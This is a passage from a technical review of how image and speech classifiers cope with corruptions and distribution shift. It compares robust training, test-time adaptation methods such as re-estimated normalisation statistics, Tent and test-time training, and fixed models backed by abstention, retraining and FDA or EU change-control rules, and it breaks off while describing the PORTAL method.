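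Finding the worst image within a given LPIPS distance is slow, because the distance depends on a network. Kireev and colleagues therefore changed the features inside the network directly, with a separate limit for each layer, without requiring that any real image could produce those features. Training this way on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours, compared with 0.8 hours for ordinary training and 9.4 hours for an earlier perceptual method. The extra hour is needed only once, and the finished network needs no more computation per image than an ordinary one.

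The table shows accuracy measured with the same type of network, averaged over all five severities. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Perceptual adversarial | 93.1% | 84.1% | 86.5% | 48.8% |
| AugMix | 95.0% | 88.6% | 88.4% | 59.3% |
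| Both | 94.8% | 89.6% | 87.1% | 61.1% |

Adversarial training improves AugMix modestly and does little by itself on larger images. Even with both methods, the network misclassified 39% of the corrupted ImageNet-100 images, compared with 13% of the clean ones. Kireev and colleagues chose settings such as ε using the test corruptions, which could have made the results look better than they should, but they report the same results when they chose the settings using separate corruptions.

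### Training on web-scale collections

Developers can also gain robustness without designing any corruptions, by training on hundreds of millions of web images. People upload photographs that are blurred, grainy, badly lit or heavily compressed, so the training images already include many kinds of degradation. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a large web collection, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found images resembling those corruptions.

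CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), is an early example of such training. It learned from 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. It can classify an image by comparing it with written class names, so it needs no training on the classes themselves. Used this way, CLIP was much more robust than networks that were trained on ImageNet's labels and were equally accurate on ordinary images.

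*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes CLIP's robustness mainly to the choice of training images, and reports that the size of the collection, the use of text and the training objective had little or no effect. Exposure to images like those in the tests cannot fully explain the robustness of such models. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), models retrained without the training images most similar to the test images lost little accuracy.

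The results for AugMix, adversarial training and the first CLIP models are now mainly of historical interest as measures of what robust training can achieve. The more recent DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2, learns from images without labels or text. *DINOv3* (2025) tests the model by keeping the trained network fixed and adding a simple classifier trained on clean ImageNet images. Its error score on ImageNet-C was 19.6, the lowest of the models compared. DINOv2 scored 24.1, and SigLIP 2, which was trained on images and text, scored 30.0.

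This leaves open how well DINOv3 would handle an unfamiliar corruption. Li and colleagues argue that a good score on ImageNet-C may only mean that a model saw the same corruptions in training. Whether the model generalised or had seen such images before matters little to an operator who expects ordinary blur or compression, but it matters when the corruption is rare on the web.

Size is a more immediate obstacle on remote devices. The largest DINOv3 model has 6.7 billion parameters, which need about 27 GB at four bytes each. The three devices that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured have between 2 and 8 GB of memory. DINOv3 also comes in smaller versions, trained to imitate the large one. The smallest has 21 million parameters (84 MB), but it loses much of the robustness. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs with corrected labels is 87.0%, only 3.4 points below the largest model's.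 On paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes, its accuracy is 60.4%, compared with 91.1% for the largest model. Renditions are a different kind of shift from corruptions, but the gap suggests that accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to how much robustness a smaller model keeps.

Large models also have weaknesses. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested six CLIP and DINOv2 models and found that nine common alterations, such as compression and blur, often changed the models' features substantially. Frosted-glass blur reduced the accuracy of one ImageNet classifier by 9.4%. Further training before deployment made the features more stable without making them less useful for other tasks. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) finds that the robustness of image-and-text models does not simply depend on the number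 of parameters and that each model family has its own weaknesses, so developers still have to test the particular model they intend to use.

### No batch, no gradient and no assumption about the stream

A robustly trained network classifies each image separately, with the same parameters and normalisation statistics every time. This gives it three practical advantages over common methods of test-time adaptation.

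A robustly trained network that stays fixed after deployment can classify the first picture after a storm immediately, because it doesn't need to collect a batch of images first. Methods that recompute the normalisation statistics usually estimate them from a group of recent images. Bhardwaj and colleagues used groups of 50, 100 and 200, and a wildlife camera that takes ten pictures a day would need five days to collect 50.

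A network that stays fixed after deployment needs no gradients, so it can run on hardware and software built only for prediction. Some adaptation methods compute gradients to find how each scale and shift parameter affects the prediction entropy, which requires working backwards through the network and keeping intermediate results in memory.

Finally, a fixed network gives the same answer for an image whether it follows 50 pictures of deer or pictures of 50 different species. A network that adapts using statistics from recent images can give different answers, because statistics estimated from 50 consecutive pictures of deer at night reflect the deer and the darkness as well as any dirt on the lens. The proportions of the classes can still affect a fixed network's overall accuracy.

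Robust training can be combined with adaptation. When Bhardwaj and colleagues adapted robustly trained networks, the average error on the most severe CIFAR-10-C corruptions fell by about 4 to 7 percentage points, depending on the method. However, their test of a standard MobileNet indicates that adaptation does not replace robust training.

### The assumption that future shifts resemble the training data

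Robust training can only prepare a network for conditions that at least roughly resemble something it saw in training. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) give the example of motion blur in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. Overlaying several shifted copies of an image produces something much like a blurred image. Networks trained on these overlays did much better on motion blur than networks trained on clean images, although they had never seen the blur itself. Training on colour changes did not help.

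The similar images can also be rare in the training set. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of images with motion blur and images with impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels very bright or dark. Error on noisy test images stayed low until the share of noisy training images fell close to zero. This favours broad training, since a few examples of each kind of degradation may be enough.

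The same finding means that good results on a benchmark may not carry over to other corruptions. AugMix leaves out the test corruptions, but its training images may still look like them. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that training cannot cover the wide range of shifts a device may meet. Mintun and colleagues built new sets of distortions to test how far robustness extends, as did Li and colleagues.

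*Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) provides an example outside these benchmarks. It compares networks pretrained with DINOv3 to networks pretrained on ImageNet's labels. After full fine-tuning, the DINOv3 networks did better on every task with ordinary colour images. On X-ray images they did worse, with or without full fine-tuning. ImageNet also consists mainly of ordinary photographs, so a lack of X-rays in the training data cannot by itself explain the difference. An operator who chose a network for its results on colour images would have chosen the weaker one for X-rays.

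## The case for adapting to unlabelled inputs

Adaptation starts after conditions have changed, so it doesn't have to anticipate them as robust training does. A camera with a dusty lens takes every picture through the same dust, so a few dozen unlabelled pictures may be enough to measure how the dust has changed the network's features. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes each unlabelled input as a hint about the distribution it came from, and proposes letting the network's parameters depend on that input.

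In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) also object to how researchers measure robustness. The usual test on ImageNet-C treats every image as if it were the first the network had seen with that kind of corruption. In practice, a car drives through the same hailstorm for many minutes, and dirt stays on a factory camera until someone cleans it. They conclude that the usual test underestimates the accuracy networks could reach in many applications, though not all.

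The three main mechanisms date from 2019 and 2020. The simplest recomputes the normalisation statistics. Tent also adjusts the scale and shift parameters to lower prediction entropy, and test-time training continues to train part of the network on an auxiliary task. Each can work with different amounts of data. Liang and colleagues distinguish methods that adapt to one batch and then reset, methods that retain what they have learned as they process a stream, and methods that process a whole collection of inputs before making any final prediction. The last kind, often called offline adaptation, doesn't suit a device that must make predictions immediately.

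### Re-estimating the normalisation statistics

Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, compute the mean and standard deviation of each channel from the batch that the network is about to classify. If the batch has n images and the channel gives a grid of H by W responses x for each of them, the new statistics are

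μ = (1/nHW) Σ x

σ² = (1/nHW) Σ (x − μ)²

where the sums run over every position in every image. The scale and shift parameters and all the other learned parameters keep their trained values. The method needs neither labels nor gradients, and takes one changed line of code.

A small example shows why this can work. Suppose that a classifier relies on a single feature z. Two classes are equally common, and their values centre on −1 and +1, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each class. The classifier chooses the second class whenever z is above 0. A faulty sensor then turns every value into

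z' = 0.5z + 2

The class centres move to 1.5 and 2.5, and the standard deviation within each class shrinks to 0.15. The centre of the first class is now ten standard deviations above the threshold, so the classifier assigns every input to the second class and its accuracy drops to 50%.

The original values had an overall mean of 0 and a variance of 1² + 0.3² = 1.09, so their standard deviation was 1.044. The faulty values have a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.5² + 0.15² = 0.2725, so their standard deviation is 0.522. Standardising them with the new statistics gives

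(z' − 2)/0.522 = 0.5z/0.522 = z/1.044

This is the number the old statistics gave for the healthy sensor. Multiplying it by 1.044 restores z, so the class centres are again at −1 and +1 and the threshold at 0 separates the classes.

The fault cancels out in the same way for any z' = az + b with a > 0, because the mean becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation becomes aσ. Nobody has to know a or b. But the batch must contain the classes in roughly their original proportions. If it came only from the second class, its mean would be 2.5 and the threshold would split that batch in half.

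In a real network, a corruption affects thousands of channels and seldom acts on them as a simple scaling and shift. Nado and colleagues found that corrupted CIFAR-10 images pushed the network's internal responses outside the range covered in training, so later layers received values they had not been trained on. New normalisation statistics brought most of the responses back into range, although their distribution still differed from the original. The correction had to be applied throughout the network. Using new statistics only in the last normalisation layer gave worse results than keeping the old ones in every layer.

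#### Results with and without robust training

Schneider and colleagues tried the method on 25 ready-made ImageNet networks. It made every family of networks more robust, typically lowering mean corruption error (the score on which 100 means as many errors as AlexNet) by about 10 points. They also applied it to networks that had already been trained for robustness. The table gives results for ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network. DeepAugment is another method that alters training images.

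| Training | No adaptation | Statistics from 8 images | Statistics from thousands of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

Adapting an ordinary network helped slightly more than training it with AugMix, and combining the two helped much more than either alone. An operator who can retrain the network therefore has reason to do both, while one who has received a finished network can use only adaptation.

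Developers could also avoid stored statistics by using group normalisation, which computes statistics separately for each image. Schneider and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, and it scored 72.4 (lower is better). This was better than the unadapted network with batch normalisation (76.7) but much worse than the adapted one (62.2). Schneider and colleagues suggest that corruptions disturb both kinds of network, but that batch normalisation leaves the disturbance where it is easy to correct.

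#### Small batches

Statistics from a few images are unreliable. Schneider and colleagues therefore mix them with the old ones:

μ̄ = N/(N + n) · μ_s + n/(N + n) · μ_t

σ̄² = N/(N + n) · σ_s² + n/(N + n) · σ_t²

Here μ_s and σ_s are the statistics of the source model, μ_t and σ_t are those of the current batch, and n is the number of images in the batch. N sets how much the source statistics count, as if they came from N additional images. With N = 0 the network uses only the current batch's statistics, and with a very large N it behaves like the source model.

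With N = 0, the adapted ResNet-50 overtook the unadapted one at a batch size of about eight images, and the gains levelled off after 16 to 32. With N = 16, even a single image could help, although its statistics had a weight of only 1/17. The best reported score for adaptation to one image was 71.4, compared with 76.7 without adaptation (lower is better).

The choice of N balances two errors. If σ_t² is the true variance under the new conditions, the expected squared error of the mixed mean is

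(N/(N + n))² (μ_t − μ_s)² + n/(N + n)² · σ_t²

where μ_t now stands for the true new mean. The first term comes from holding on to old statistics, and the second from having only n images. Take a batch of eight, a variance of 1 and a mild shift in the mean of 0.1. With N = 0 the expected error is 0.125, and with N = 16 it is about 0.018, so mixing helps a great deal.

For the faulty sensor, where the mean moves by 2 and the new variance is 0.2725, the comparison reverses, giving 0.034 with N = 0 and about 1.8 with N = 16. The mixed mean would be only 0.67 on average, still below both class centres, so the classifier would keep choosing the second class every time. Schneider and colleagues recommend an N between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images. This suits modest shifts, but in the sensor example, even with N = 16, a batch would need more than 48 images to move the mean past the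 centre of the first class.

Other methods collect statistics over time, so a wildlife camera that takes ten pictures a day doesn't have to wait for a full batch. *Tempora* (2026) describes AdaBN as keeping a moving average of the statistics of successive batches. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) calls it unrealistic to rely on a particular batch size in deployment. It describes MixNorm, which estimates statistics for each image and refines them with a moving average over earlier images. TTN, which Niu and colleagues review, learns a separate mixing weight for each channel based on the channel's sensitivity to shifts.

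Nado and colleagues also tested a simpler method, in which they computed the statistics from the first batch of 500 images in each corrupted dataset and reused them for all later batches. The results were only marginally worse than when they recomputed the statistics for every batch. This partly answers the objection that an adapting network can give different answers for the same image. A device could collect images after a storm, update its statistics once, and then classify images one by one with fixed parameters. But it would need some way to know that conditions had changed, and it would have to classify the first images with the old statistics.

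#### Where new statistics do not help

Re-estimation corrects changes that the images in a batch have in common. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, re-estimating the statistics reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Nado and colleagues had somewhat better results with up to 19 kinds of corruption at once, but they measured calibration, or how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy.

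The method can also do harm when little has changed. On ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected by the same procedure as the original ImageNet, Nado and colleagues found that new statistics lowered accuracy from 62.02% to 58.32%. The old statistics still described such photographs well, and a single batch gave a poorer estimate. In Schneider and colleagues' experiments, the method left the error above 99% on ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs chosen because networks misclassify them.

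The most important limit for current practice is that adaptation may not help networks with very large training sets. In Schneider and colleagues' study, adaptation improved the score of a network trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7 (lower is better). After pretraining on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the same type of network scored 51.7 without adaptation and 51.6 with it. A larger version got slightly worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. Nado and colleagues also found that adaptation hurt a network pretrained on 300 million images, and suspect that its old statistics already reflected many kinds of degraded images. New statistics therefore look most useful for small networks with limited training data, which are also the ones that fit on remote devices.

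### Tent

New statistics undo a change in the features without taking the task into account. Tent adds a second correction that depends on the network's predictions. Wang and colleagues chose to reduce prediction entropy because they found it related to error. On corrupted images from CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, predictions with lower entropy were wrong less often, and stronger corruption raised the entropy.

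For a batch of B images, the loss is the average entropy of the predictions:

L = −(1/B) Σ_i Σ_c p_c(x_i) log p_c(x_i)

The inner sum runs over the classes and the outer one over the images. Tent changes only the scale and shift parameters, γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. It proceeds as follows:

1. At the start, discard the source model's normalisation statistics.
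2. When a batch arrives, compute new statistics layer by layer and output the predictions.
3. Work backwards through the network to find how the average entropy depends on each γ and β.
4. Move each of them a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy: γ ← γ − η ∂L/∂γ and β ← β − η ∂L/∂β, where η is the learning rate.
5. Use the new values for the next batch.

The network makes its predictions for each batch before it is updated on that batch. The predictions therefore use the batch's own statistics, but they benefit only from updates based on the entropy of earlier images. A second pass through the network would apply the new update to the same batch, but would require more computation.

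#### Why one input is not enough

Entropy has a trivial minimum for a single input. Take two classes and let the network produce a score s, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) as the probability of the second class. The entropy then changes with the score at the rate

dH/ds = −s p(1 − p)

A step that lowers the entropy therefore moves the score further from zero. If the network is given only one input, Tent can reduce the entropy almost to zero by continuing to move the score in that direction. The predicted class does not change, so an incorrect prediction only becomes more confident.

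All the inputs in a batch share the same γ and β. Suppose three inputs have scores of −2, −1 and 0.5, and β is added to each score. Their individual effects on β, s p(1 − p), are −0.21, −0.20 and +0.12. The average is about −0.10, so β falls, and the third input's score falls with it. If the steps continue, that score drops below zero and the prediction switches to the first class because of the two clearer predictions. This is an improvement if the third input belongs to the first class, and a new error otherwise. Sharing parameters makes the trivial solution harder to reach but doesn't rule it out, since a batch also has low entropy when the network confidently assigns every image to one class.

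#### Results from 2020

On ImageNet-C, Tent averaged 44.0% error over all severities while adapting to the images as they arrived. Training on adversarial noise, the best robust training method that used no outside images, averaged 50.2%, and AugMix averaged 51.7%. Tent did better than adversarial noise training on every type of corruption except noise, which that method had trained on. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but these results are why entropy became the field's standard objective.

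Much of the improvement came from the new statistics, which alone gave an error of 49.9% in Wang and colleagues' experiments. They give no average for the unadapted network, but Schneider and colleagues measured 60.8% for a network of the same type. On that comparison, the new statistics account for roughly two thirds of the improvement and the entropy step for the rest.

The entropy step has a distinct effect on the features. Wang and colleagues compared the features of noisy images with those of the same images without noise. New statistics made the two more alike. Tent moved the noisy features further from the clean ones and closer to those of a network adapted with the correct labels. Adapting on one set of corrupted images also lowered the error on another.

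Tent depends on the source model being right often enough to start with. A network trained on house numbers misclassified 18.2% of handwritten digits, and Tent reduced this to 10.0% in a single pass through the data. When the network was trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers, the hard shift mentioned earlier, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Tent also did not help on ImageNet-V2 or on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10, where networks make more errors for reasons that aren't visible in the images.

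Wang and colleagues also tried updating all the parameters instead of only γ and β, but this never improved on the source model. Later methods have changed other parts, such as the text prompt in networks that match images with words. Niu and colleagues advise adjusting as small a part of the network as the expected shift allows, particularly when changes to the network persist from one input to the next.

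### Test-time training

Test-time training replaces the entropy objective with a task that has known answers. Sun and colleagues rotate each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train the network to predict the rotation. The computer applies the rotation, so the correct label is always available. If a network can't identify the rotation of a noisy picture of a horse, its features are probably poorly suited to noisy images, and changing them until it can may also help it recognise the horse.

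The network has the shape of a Y. Its early layers, with parameters θ_e, serve both tasks. They lead to one branch that names the object, with parameters θ_m, and another that names the rotation, with parameters θ_s. Before deployment, developers train all three parts together on labelled images by minimising the average of

l_m(x, y; θ_m, θ_e) + l_s(x; θ_s, θ_e)

where l_m is the loss on the main task and l_s the loss on the rotation task. After deployment the label y is missing, so only the second loss is available. For each new image, the method adjusts the shared layers to reduce it:

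min over θ_e of l_s(x; θ_s, θ_e)

The main branch then classifies the image using the changed features.

In the standard version, the network takes ten gradient steps on randomly cropped and flipped copies of one image, makes its prediction and returns to its original parameters. The method can therefore adapt to a single image, which Tent can't do. The online version takes one step per image and keeps the updated parameters for the next. Sun and colleagues used group normalisation because copies of a single image give poor batch statistics, so their gains come from the auxiliary task, not from re-estimated statistics.

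At severity 5 of CIFAR-10-C, the online version of test-time training had an average error of 20.4%. Sun and colleagues compared it with a domain adaptation method that also used rotations but trained on the labelled source images and the entire unlabelled test set together. Despite having more information, that method had an average error of 22.6% and did worse on 13 of the 15 corruptions. Their explanation is that domain adaptation has to find features that suit both old and new images, while test-time training may forget the old ones. This supports adaptation in general, because an adapted network needs to suit only its current conditions, while a robustly trained network has to handle clear weather, fog and sensor noise with one set of parameters.

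The conditions may also change as the network runs. When Sun and colleagues gradually increased the noise from the lowest severity to the highest, errors rose under every method, but more slowly under online test-time training than in the same network without adaptation.

Test-time training requires developers to build the second branch before deployment, so an operator who receives an ordinary classifier can't add the method without retraining. The method also has no clear advantage in accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, its error was 17.5%, against 17.3% for new statistics alone and 14.3% for Tent. On CIFAR-10.1, however, where Tent brought no improvement, the standard version of test-time training lowered the error from 16.7% to 15.9%.

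#### The gradient condition

Reducing the rotation loss helps only if the same change also reduces the main loss. Let g_m and g_s be the gradients of the two losses with respect to the shared parameters. A gradient lists how fast a loss rises as each parameter increases. After a small step of size η against g_s, the main loss is approximately

l_m(θ − η g_s) ≈ l_m(θ) − η ⟨g_m, g_s⟩

The inner product ⟨g_m, g_s⟩ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. It is positive when the gradients point in broadly similar directions. For example, if g_m = (2, 1) and g_s = (1, 1), the inner product is 3, and a step of 0.1 lowers the main loss by about 0.3. If g_s = (−1, 1), the inner product is −1, and the same step raises the main loss by about 0.1, even though it improves the rotation task.

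Sun and colleagues proved that one sufficiently small step will lower the main loss if that loss is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped), both gradients have limited size, and their inner product exceeds some positive number ε. Losses in deep networks are not convex, so the researchers also tested the relationship experimentally. Across the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, the correlation between the average inner product and the improvement in test error was 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online version.

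An operator can't check the condition on a deployed device, because g_m depends on the missing label, but knowledge of the images can still help predict where it will fail. In a test on video frames, online test-time training raised accuracy from 15.5% to 22.4% for dogs and from 66.7% to 77.8% for ships, but left it at 70.2% for airplanes. Many of the airplane frames had black margins on two sides, which revealed the rotation without looking at the airplane. In others the airplane was surrounded by sky, and even a person could not have told which way up the picture was.

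The same reasoning applies to Tent, with entropy in place of the rotation loss. In the example with two classes, suppose that the second class is correct. The ordinary loss is −log p, and it changes with the score at the rate −(1 − p). Multiplying this by the rate for entropy gives

(−(1 − p)) × (−s p(1 − p)) = s p(1 − p)²

This is positive exactly when s is positive, meaning the network already predicts the correct class. For a single input with two classes, lowering the entropy therefore reduces the true loss if the prediction is right and increases it if the prediction is wrong. Batches and additional classes complicate the analysis, but the result fits the failure on house numbers, where the source model misclassified most images.

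Later work has looked for auxiliary tasks that match the main one better. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) hides parts of each image and trains the network to fill them in. Niu and colleagues also describe methods that train the network so that the gradients of the two tasks agree. They still list a mismatch between the tasks as the typical reason this family of methods fails.

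### When adaptation helps on CIFAR-10-C

Averages over a benchmark can hide conditions in which adaptation does harm. In August 2026, Guha Majumdar and Saha separately reported results for each of the 75 conditions in CIFAR-10-C. They used one Wide ResNet with ordinary training, and for each condition they gave a fresh copy 10,000 images in batches of 200. The table shows accuracy averaged over the 15 corruptions.

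| Severity | Source model | New statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90% | 90.37% | 90.87% |
| 2 | 81.34% | 88.33% | 89.12% |
| 3 | 74.92% | 86.50% | 87.55% |
| 4 | 67.64% | 83.38% | 84.79% |
| 5 | 56.49% | 79.56% | 81.42% |

Both methods recovered more accuracy as the corruption became stronger. On impulse noise at severity 5, the hardest condition for the source model, accuracy rose from 27.08% to 63.73% with new statistics and to 66.96% with Tent. Averaged over all 75 conditions, new statistics gained 12.17 percentage points and Tent gained 13.29. New statistics, which need no gradients, therefore achieved about nine tenths of Tent's improvement, a larger share than on ImageNet-C. Guha Majumdar and Saha consider it well established that both methods improve on the source model, but not that Tent is better than new statistics, because the uncertainty ranges for the two gains overlap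 widely.

The gains varied greatly with the type of corruption (in percentage points, averaged over all severities):

| Type of corruption | New statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 25.94 | 27.95 |
| Blur | 14.40 | 15.42 |
| Digital | 7.26 | 8.37 |
| Weather | 4.55 | 5.10 |

The small gain for weather matters for outdoor cameras. The source model kept more of its accuracy on weather-affected images than on noisy ones, so there was less to recover. The small gain therefore doesn't mean that adapted networks do badly in snow or fog.

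New statistics lowered accuracy in seven conditions: brightness at severities 1 to 3, fog at severities 1 and 2, and contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. Tent lowered it in the same conditions except fog at severity 2. In all of these, the source model was already right on at least 90% of the images. The losses were small. For brightness at severity 1, accuracy fell by 0.79 points with new statistics and by 1.14 points with Tent. Tent lowered accuracy more in such conditions, which fits the idea that sharpening predictions helps little when they are already good.

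Whether the losses matter depends on how often a device encounters each condition. Suppose Tent lowers a camera's accuracy by 1.14 points on ordinary days and raises it by 24.93 points, the average gain at severity 5, on bad days. Adaptation then raises the camera's overall accuracy if more than about 4% of its images come from bad days. A camera that rarely encounters anything worse than a slight change in brightness would do better with the source model.

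Batch size made little difference to accuracy. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested batches of 32, 128 and 512 images on six corruptions at severities 3 and 5. The source model's average accuracy was 68.51%. New statistics raised it to 82.27% with batches of 32 and 83.62% with batches of 512. Tent did best with batches of 128 (85.06%) and slightly worse with 512 (84.77%). The decline may be because larger batches mean fewer updates for the same number of images, but the experiment did not vary batch size and the number of updates separately.

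Every batch contained a single corruption at a single severity, so all its images shared the same shift, which favoured adaptation. The study also covers only one network and one set of very small images, and adaptation could do harm under different conditions with another network.

### Speech with background noise

The methods make few assumptions specific to photographs. Shao, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Test-time Adaptation for Audio Classification under Background Noise*, applied them to recordings of single spoken words. They turned each recording into a spectrogram, a picture of the strength of each frequency over time, and classified it with a ResNet-50. Then they added noise from an exercise bike at a tenth of the speech's power. The table gives the percentage of recordings the network misclassified.

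| Test recordings | Source model | New statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioMNIST (spoken digits) | 69.40% | 15.63% | 12.44% |
| SpeechCommands (30 words), published test set | 57.53% | 83.88% | 79.20% |
| SpeechCommands, random test set | 33.30% | 26.41% | 19.78% |

On AudioMNIST, both methods removed more than three quarters of the errors. On the published test set of SpeechCommands, the same methods made a poor network much worse under the same noise. Shao and colleagues attribute this failure to differences between the test and training recordings, because both methods helped again when they took their test recordings at random from the original training set. The number of words doesn't explain the failure, since Tent's error was still above 63% when they kept only the ten digits. The exercise bike noise doesn't explain it either, since artificial Gaussian noise produced the same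 pattern. An uneven mix of words within the batches is another possible cause, but these comparisons don't isolate it.

They also tried test-time training. Rotating a spectrogram makes little sense, so the auxiliary task was to tell whether a recording had been shifted in time, and in which direction. This lowered the error on AudioMNIST from 55.36% to 51.46% but raised it on the published SpeechCommands set from 8.53% to 10.86%. A more elaborate method, CoNMix, reduced the error on both, to 5.31% and 8.32%, but it goes through the entire test set before predicting, and the researchers changed its loss for each dataset.

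On the same noisy SpeechCommands recordings, the source model for test-time training had an error of 8.53% before any adaptation, while the one for Tent had an error of 57.53%. This gap of 49 points is larger than any gain or loss from adaptation on that test set. The two networks differed in both depth and training, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference mattered.

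## The case for a fixed model supported by a few labels

Adaptation can make a network much worse, as it did on the published SpeechCommands test set. Shao and colleagues noticed this because they knew the correct word for each recording. An operator with the same recordings but no labels would have had no direct way to detect it.

The main argument for keeping the source model fixed is that developers have measured its accuracy on labelled examples, while nobody has measured the accuracy of the version that adaptation produces an hour later. The source model may still do badly in new conditions, so developers may need to change it, but they need labels from those conditions to show that a change helps.

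Operators can follow this rule in two ways. They can keep the model fixed, send doubtful inputs to a person, and retrain once they have labelled data. Or they can use active adaptation, in which the system requests a few labels as it runs and uses them to choose between predictions or to adjust the model.

### Abstention and retraining

A classifier abstains when it declines to answer, usually because its confidence is below a threshold. Suppose a network would misclassify 200 of 1,000 images, and 100 of those errors are among the 200 images it is least confident about. If it passes those 200 images to a person, its error rate falls from 20% on the full set to 12.5% on the 800 it keeps. At 10 seconds an image, the person works for about 33 minutes.

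Abstention does not catch errors that the model makes with high confidence. The model also tends to abstain more often as conditions get worse, because stronger corruption raises prediction entropy. In fog, a threshold chosen in clear weather may send most of the images to a person.

The person's answers can serve as labels, but they don't reliably show overall accuracy. In the example, the network is right on only 50% of the images it passes on, compared with 80% of all images. A random sample avoids this problem. If the network is right on 80 of 100 randomly chosen images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%, which is enough to show a fall from 95% but not from 85%. Near 90% accuracy, about 400 labels narrow the margin to three percentage points either way. An operator can set a minimum accuracy in advance and treat any lower result as an alarm. Alarms that use only unlabelled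 inputs can react sooner, but they don't measure accuracy directly.

If accuracy has fallen too far, engineers retrain the model on labelled data from the new conditions, test the new version on labelled examples kept out of training, and then install it. Retraining suits lasting changes, such as a hospital's new scanner. Until the new version is ready, the hospital must rely on the old model, with abstention, or on its radiologists alone.

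### Why regulators worry about models that change

A regulator authorises a medical device using evidence about a particular version. If the software changes itself, that evidence may no longer apply to the software in use, and two hospitals that bought the same product may have different models. In the United States, a company generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

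A predetermined change control plan offers a way round repeated applications. The company describes future changes in its original application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and recommends that a plan have three parts. The FDA's December 2024 version explains them in detail:

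- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. It states how often they will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether all devices will change in the same way.
- The modification protocol covers data, retraining, testing and installation, and sets the required test results in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will reduce the risks.

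The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A company that departs from its plan may need a new application, and the FDA can seize the product in some cases.

Retraining fits this scheme well. The 2024 version gives two examples of changes that may suit a plan: retraining on new data from the intended patients, and extending a product to other makes of scanner. In both cases the company can test the new model before any hospital uses it.

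The FDA also considers plans for automatic updates, which it calls "continuous learning". It warns that they add complexity, suggests that companies limit the range of updates, and advises them to discuss their plans with the agency early. Tent would be hard to fit into such a plan because it changes the model after every batch, and nobody tests the result before the next batch arrives. A company could limit how far the scale and shift parameters may move and test a sample of models within those limits, but the results would cover only the conditions in its test data.

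Few companies use these plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers found authorised plans for only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025.

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has a similar rule for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks whether they meet the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn in use, it exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation. Recital 128, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds that the original assessment must have covered those changes.

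A provider can describe Tent's procedure in advance, but not the parameters or accuracy that will result from an unknown data stream. The exemption refers to changes in performance as well as in the system, so describing the procedure may not be enough. The question will matter more once the requirements apply. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

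Both sets of rules allow a company to change a model if it plans and tests the changes, so they favour retraining over unsupervised adaptation but don't require the model to stay fixed permanently. They have little relevance to a wildlife camera, so its operator has to judge the risk of adaptation without their guidance.

### PORTAL

A system can also use labels to decide, batch by batch, whether to adapt at all. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced PORTAL, a method that makes this decision by choosing between several candidate sets of predictions. In the main experiments, one candidate comes from the unchanged model and another from the model with new normalisation statistics. A third averages the unchanged model's predictions for an image and its mirror image, and a fourth does the same with the new statistics.

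PORTAL handles each batch as follows:

1. Every candidate classifies the whole batch. These predictions stay fixed from then on, so a label cannot influence the predictions it will test.
2. PORTAL divides the batch into inputs that it may ask a person to label and inputs that still need a final prediction.
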